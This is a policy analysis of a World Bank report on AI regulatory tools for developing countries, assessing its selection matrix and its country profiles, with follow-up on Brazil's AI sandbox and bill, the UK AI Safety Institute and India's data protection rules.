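A sandbox requires active companies, substantial resources and the legal power to relax rules, and this country has few rules to relax. Applying existing laws requires those laws to be robust. A horizontal AI law suits a country with a clear gap in its regulation, which this country has, but it would be expensive to write and enforce. Targeted rules are more promising because their cost depends on their scope. The country might manage a narrow law on automated welfare decisions, for instance, though according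 to the matrix, targeted rules also require high trust.

Only two of the eight rows fit without difficulty, international agreements and national principles, and both are soft law.

### Weak states and weak tools

The matrix therefore directs the countries with the least protection to the tools that are hardest to enforce, partly because it mixes need with ability. The poorest countries often have gaps in regulation, which are a reason to want a horizontal law, but also lack money, which is a reason not to attempt one. The matrix gives no way to weigh one against the other.

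The advice to begin with data governance also doesn't fit any row of the table. The country in the example would need to pass its first data protection law, but the row on existing laws is for countries that already have some, and the other two rows on hard law cover new laws for AI.

As a safeguard for governments that start with soft law, Appaya and Ng recommend transparency requirements during the "wait and see" period. But companies can ignore a request for information unless a law or contract obliges them to answer, so a country without binding rules would need one for this safeguard to work.

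The report's own example shows why voluntary disclosure isn't enough. In November 2023, eight leading AI companies promised to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute had been given access to most models only after release, though Google DeepMind alone had offered a form of pre-release access. Appaya and Ng conclude that such institutes may need mandatory transparency and audits to do their job. A small low-income country has little chance of getting voluntary access if the British government struggled to get it.

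Still, there are good reasons for the report's approach. An unenforced law protects no one, and it may do harm if the public assumes the problem is under control. Appaya and Ng also write that waiting should not rule out further action. They point out that legislators can readily require transparency and accountability by law without referring to a particular technology, and give Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal bodies as an example. A poor country could impose similar duties on its own agencies without confronting a foreign company.

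On this reading, the country in the illustration would publish principles now, require transparency from its own agencies and suppliers, and pass a data protection law once it could enforce one. This is sound advice, but readers have to assemble it from several parts of the report, and an official who relied on the matrix alone would probably stop at the principles.

Some governments are more ambitious than the matrix suggests. The World Bank classes Bangladesh as "nascent" but also lists it among the countries where the institutions in charge of AI favour binding laws. But the list is based on national strategies, and a government can plan a law much more easily than it can enforce one.

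### Conflicting advice on sandboxes

The selection matrix contradicts the report's summary table on sandboxes. The summary table recommends sandboxes for nascent AI industries, but the matrix lists them as relevant to "more developed AI markets with active players". The summary table also mentions limited capacity. Even if this means the capacity of companies, the contradiction remains, because a market can't be both nascent and more developed.

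The Tony Blair Institute adds to the disagreement by recommending sandboxes and pilot programmes as particularly valuable in the Global South, where it says they let policymakers learn in a "cost-effective manner". But it gives no cost figures, and the sandbox it describes in most detail is in Dubai, a wealthy city.

The World Bank's 2020 study of financial sandboxes is better evidence. It found that sandboxes are expensive, and both of the report's tables also list them as expensive. A small regulator should therefore probably avoid running one alone. Regional testbeds, which the Tony Blair Institute also recommends, might let several countries share the cost.

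### Another route for the same readers

The Tony Blair Institute proposes a simpler five-step process. A government defines its objectives, establishes ethical principles and chooses a regulatory "posture", such as acting before harms appear or responding to them afterwards. It then designs measures for particular stages of an AI system's life and keeps revising them.

The Tony Blair Institute, like the selection matrix, recommends principles as a starting point for governments with limited capacity. But its guide is mainly about hard law, and principles are only the second of five steps towards it. The guide therefore treats principles as preparation for laws, while Appaya and Ng present the two as options to compare. If the country in the illustration followed these steps, it would know what to do next.

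The Tony Blair Institute also advises governments to concentrate on the stages they can see and influence most, such as deployment. This suits countries that import AI, because a small regulator may never find out how a foreign company trained its model, but it can set conditions for the local hospital or bank that uses it.

The process is less convincing given the resources it would require. The Tony Blair Institute bases its analysis of regulatory postures on the EU and ten countries with relatively mature AI ecosystems, none of them low-income. It also asks governments to assess how each measure would affect economic growth, jobs, national security, consumers, trade and the climate, which would be a lot of work for a single small telecoms regulator.

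## The country examples since 2024, and who has used the report

In the annex, Appaya and Ng profile ten countries in thirteen pages to show how governments combine the regulatory tools. A ministry that found little help in the selection matrix might look there for a country like its own. Each profile has one part for soft law and sandboxes and another for hard law, but none for industry self-governance. The table lists the main items in each profile as they stood in December 2024, with each country's World Bank income group at the time.

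| Country | Income group | Soft law or sandbox | Hard law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Upper-middle | Data protection sandbox | A bill for a horizontal AI law |
| United States | High | Voluntary risk management framework | Executive order of 2023; existing laws |
| China | Upper-middle | Security standard for generative AI | Separate rules for algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI |
| United Kingdom | High | National principles; AI Safety Institute | Existing regulators |
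| India | Lower-middle | Seven principles for responsible AI | Data protection act, not yet in force |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | Draft national strategy | Existing laws on data, cybercrime and copyright |
| Singapore | High | Model frameworks; AI Verify | Road traffic and health product laws |
| Rwanda | Low | National AI policy of 2023 | Data protection law of 2021 |
| United Arab Emirates | High | Ethics principles and guides | Interim licences for AI projects |
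| Estonia | High | National AI strategy | EU AI Act |

Five of the ten countries are low- or middle-income, which is a small share for a report aimed mainly at developing countries. Rwanda is the only one that is both poor and small. The other four (China, India, Nigeria and Brazil) are among the world's ten most populous countries, so foreign companies have good reason to obey their rules.

Rwanda's profile is therefore the most relevant to many of the intended readers, but it is one of the shortest. The technology ministry and the utilities regulator led the drafting of the national AI policy, with support from a programme of the German development agency GIZ and from The Future Society, a non-profit. The regulator was also supposed to put ethical guidelines into practice. Appaya and Ng list three existing laws that could apply to AI, but they don't discuss how many of the regulator's staff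 work on AI, what the policy cost, or whether anyone has enforced the data protection law against an AI system.

### Brazil's sandbox

According to the annex, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, launched an AI sandbox pilot in October 2023, whose impact was still unclear because it was at an early stage. But ANPD (2023) shows that the authority had only opened a public consultation, on 2 October 2023, to gather ideas for a sandbox. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*, the ANPD invited companies to apply on 27 June 2025. The first cycle began on 18 March 2026.

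ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*, the first monitoring report, names three participants in the sandbox. Metatext makes a security platform for AI agents, Synapse AI makes a system for managing the flow of people on railways, and Prevvine makes a medical tool that uses language models adapted to Brazil. Older accounts name IA Greenworld instead of Prevvine. In ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025*, IA Greenworld came third with 14.10 points and Prevvine fourth with 14.00, but Prevvine was in the sandbox by the time the first cycle began.

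The plan is for six cycles, each with three phases. A company first fills in forms about its system and how mature the technology is. Testers then run tests designed for that system, and finally the company receives a written opinion to guide the next cycle. A centre at the University of São Paulo handles the technical side. For Prevvine, five health professionals from different parts of Brazil will each give the system 30 prompts and assess the answers. These 150 prompts should reveal common faults but could easily miss a rare and dangerous one.

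The first cycle never got beyond the first phase. The university team needed three rounds of adjustments to connect Prevvine's system to its evaluation software. Synapse needed a secure connection and a dedicated machine. Metatext narrowed its tests to how transparent its tool is and whether bank customers' data stays anonymous.

The sandbox is due to run until December 2026, according to the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The last meeting listed for the first cycle was on 23 April, which left about eight months for the other five cycles.

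This is better evidence on AI sandboxes than Appaya and Ng had in 2024. It supports the selection matrix, which recommends sandboxes only for more developed markets and lists their cost as a drawback. Brazil has an established data protection authority and a major university willing to help, yet it spent a whole cycle preparing to test three companies. A small regulator without such a partner would probably struggle to run even one test.

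### Brazil's bill

Bill 2338/2023 would regulate AI across sectors. Appaya and Ng describe three levels of risk in the bill: excessive, high and non-high. It would prohibit uses with excessive risk. Providers of all other systems would need arrangements for transparency, data governance and security. Providers of high-risk systems would also have to keep technical documentation and logs, test reliability, make their systems explainable and reduce discriminatory bias.

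The bill would also give people rights, including the right to have a decision explained and discriminatory bias corrected. It would set rules on civil liability, require notice of AI incidents and create a public database of high-risk systems with their impact assessments.

Each provider makes a preliminary assessment of how risky its own system is. A company that rates its system as non-high risk avoids the heavier duties unless someone checks. The version in the annex left the executive to choose the authority that would check these ratings.

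Brazil's Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, five days after the date of the World Bank report. Its special committee had received almost 200 amendments and reached a deal between the party groups, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The Senate sent the text to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). In April, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a committee with 33 full members (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

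In December 2025 Brazil's government sent Congress a companion bill to create a national AI system coordinated by the ANPD. Under the bill, an existing regulator would supervise the law, which is one of the three options that Appaya and Ng compare.

The vote was then delayed repeatedly. Motta and the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had agreed to have a final opinion ready by 19 May 2026 and hold a vote on 27 May, according to TozziniFreire, which attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. On 9 June Motta postponed the vote because the Chamber was still working on its text and wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco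 Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026).

*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October, along with 37 other proposals attached to it. The bill was still there on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reported that it would require AI developers to pay rights holders. The annex mentions only copyright exceptions for data mining. A law could contain both, but a publisher or AI company that relied on the annex would misunderstand what was at stake.

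### Brazil's narrower rules

While Congress debated the bill, other Brazilian bodies made their own rules. TozziniFreire describes a resolution by the Federal Council of Medicine that took effect on 26 August 2026. Doctors keep the final say over diagnosis and treatment, and AI systems may not directly give patients a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision. Medical institutions that develop or buy AI must set up internal procedures to ensure safety, quality and ethics.

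In April 2025 the telecoms regulator, Anatel, instead made eight principles, including fairness, transparency, sustainability and pluralism, binding on telecoms companies that use AI. These closely resemble the national principles that Appaya and Ng class as soft law, and making them binding does not make them clearer. It is much harder to check whether a telecoms company's fraud detection system respects pluralism than whether a chatbot has given a patient a diagnosis.

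Brazil still has no horizontal AI law, but it has targeted rules, a data protection authority that has acted against Meta, and a small sandbox. This supports Appaya and Ng's claim that countries will usually combine several tools.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US profile prominently features President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which directed federal agencies to work on AI risks ranging from biosecurity to discrimination. Elsewhere in the report, Appaya and Ng cite the order as requiring developers to red-team high-risk generative models, which means having people try to make the models fail. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than seven weeks after the World Bank published the report.

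The typology distinguishes binding measures from voluntary ones but does not cover how easily they can be undone. A president can issue an executive order quickly, and the next president can cancel it just as quickly. Brazil's bill is slow to pass but would be hard to repeal if it became law. A government that chooses a decree for its speed should consider how easily a later government could cancel it.

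Other parts of the US profile depend less on who is president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had explained how existing anti-discrimination law applies to algorithms in lending, and the Federal Trade Commission had said it would use its powers over unfair and deceptive practices against AI scams. A new administration can withdraw guidance or enforce the law less, but only Congress can repeal the statutes.

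The UK profile lists the government's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute as separate measures, although the taskforce had become the institute in November 2023. The report's evidence that companies were withholding models from the institute dated from April 2024. But in November 2024, before the report came out, the UK institute and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested ahead of the model's release. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

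The joint test shows that voluntary access can work, at least when a government has skilled testers and the company agrees, but a company can still refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute had recommended giving the UK institute legal power to demand models, training data and documentation, and letting it and other regulators block unsafe releases. Appaya and Ng list these proposals but do not go as far themselves.

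### India and Nigeria

Appaya and Ng correctly reported that India had no horizontal AI law. They pointed to two other possible sources of AI regulation, the proposed Digital India Act, which was mainly about internet platforms but might have regulated high-risk AI systems, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which had passed in 2023 but was not yet in force.

In November 2025 the Indian government published AI governance guidelines that relied on existing laws instead of proposing a new one for AI. The same month, it issued the rules needed to bring the data protection act into force in stages, more than two years after Parliament had passed the act. India's experience is a reason for caution about the advice to use existing laws, since years can go by after a law is passed before a regulator can use it. Narrower measures may be available in the meantime. India's securities regulator,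 for example, had required reports on the use of AI in finance since January 2019.

Nigeria's profile is based mainly on a draft national strategy from August 2024. The draft proposed an expert group on AI ethics, national principles, a framework for managing risk and a body to oversee compliance. It also recommended the American risk management framework as a guide. Because these were still only proposals, the profile is better evidence of what Nigerian officials wanted than of how Nigeria governed AI.

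Appaya and Ng also write that Nigeria "currently has not proposed any AI legislation". Such a claim would require a search of parliamentary records, and they don't cite one. They link to a passage in the White & Case tracker that begins "There is currently no specific", which appears to be about the law in force. A country can have no AI law while its legislators are considering several bills. The same profile mentions that the draft strategy called for legislative reforms, so the statement doesn't imply that Nigeria had ruled out hard law.

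The country profiles remain most accurate where Appaya and Ng describe what a regulator had already done under an existing power. They are most out of date on bills, drafts and announcements, which the layout makes easy to mistake for measures in force. In Brazil's case, the consultation became a sandbox, and the bill appears under "hard law".

### How the World Bank has promoted and reused the report

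The report hedges on whether regulation helps innovation, but Appaya is more confident in her post on the World Bank's blog. She writes that governance and innovation are not a "zero-sum" game, because regulation creates a level playing field and encourages trust and adoption, which fosters innovation. The post begins and ends with Somanasi, a Kenyan chatbot that helps students with the school curriculum, as an example of what well-governed AI could do. But Appaya doesn't explain how Kenya governs the chatbot or which of the four tools would apply to it.

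On its web page for Appaya and Ng's report, the Bank repeats the point about trust and advises countries to choose tools that suit local conditions. Like the blog post, the page is publicity, and it contains no evidence that any government has followed the advice.

The World Bank's 2025 slides make more substantial use of the report. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body, hosts them on its website, so they have at least reached an organisation that works with small states. The slides repeat the report's four tools and six dimensions, including the mistaken "consumer-centric". They cite Brazil's bill and the EU AI Act as examples of hard law that "results in binding legal frameworks", although the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on the bill.

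The Bank's slides reuse the report's descriptions of governance tools but omit the selection matrix and the procedure from objectives to monitoring, which were supposed to help governments choose among them. Officials who see only the slides therefore miss that guidance, though this may be no great loss given the matrix's faults.

A new analysis of 30 national AI strategies replaces them. Healthcare, agriculture and education are the top priorities, and predictive analytics and automation are the most common uses. Rich countries are more likely to have dedicated AI offices or arrangements that involve several agencies. Specialised AI bodies, such as those in Singapore and Saudi Arabia, lead in experimenting with sandboxes.

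A count across 30 strategies is better than hand-picked examples, but the categories are loosely defined. The UK, for instance, is an example of both a specialised AI body and coordination between ministries.

### Citation and influence

A citation outside the Bank, such as the article in Business Monthly, shows that someone has noticed the report, but not that it has affected a decision. Showing an effect on policy would require a law or strategy written after December 2024 that took something distinctive from the report, such as its selection matrix, or an official's account of how the report changed a decision. A general reference to sandboxes or risk levels would prove little, because both were widely used before the report.

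The report could not have inspired its best-known Latin American examples, because they were already under way when it was published. Brazil's authority had been consulting on its sandbox since 2023, and the Senate passed the AI bill within a week of the report's publication. Chile's government had introduced its bill seven months earlier. Appaya and Ng learned from these measures, though their report could still influence how either country amends its bill.

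### Promised follow-up

At the end of the report, Appaya and Ng promise further papers on what countries need before they can use AI, and toolkits for writing national AI strategies. In its slides, the World Bank lists help with AI strategies among its work in individual countries and describes a new AI Academy for department directors and their deputies. The Academy teaches through policy simulations and practical exercises, and offers courses for sectors such as agriculture and education. Its curriculum includes readiness assessments and governance frameworks, so it could address the report's concern about a shortage of officials who understand AI. Ministries that cannot send anyone would still need written guidance, such as the promised toolkits.

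The other promise is a project to design governance, risk mitigation and safeguards for Bank-funded projects that have AI components. Appaya and Ng mention it, though it isn't in the slides, and say the money comes from a trust fund for human rights and inclusion. This promise could matter more because the Bank can make such safeguards a condition of its financing, while its advice isn't binding. If the Bank paid for a welfare system that used AI, for example, it could require the government to test the system for bias and give people a way to appeal. Ng is particularly interested in this kind of influence, and the report cites his forthcoming chapter on development banks, subtitled "Infrastructure as Regulation in the Global Majority".
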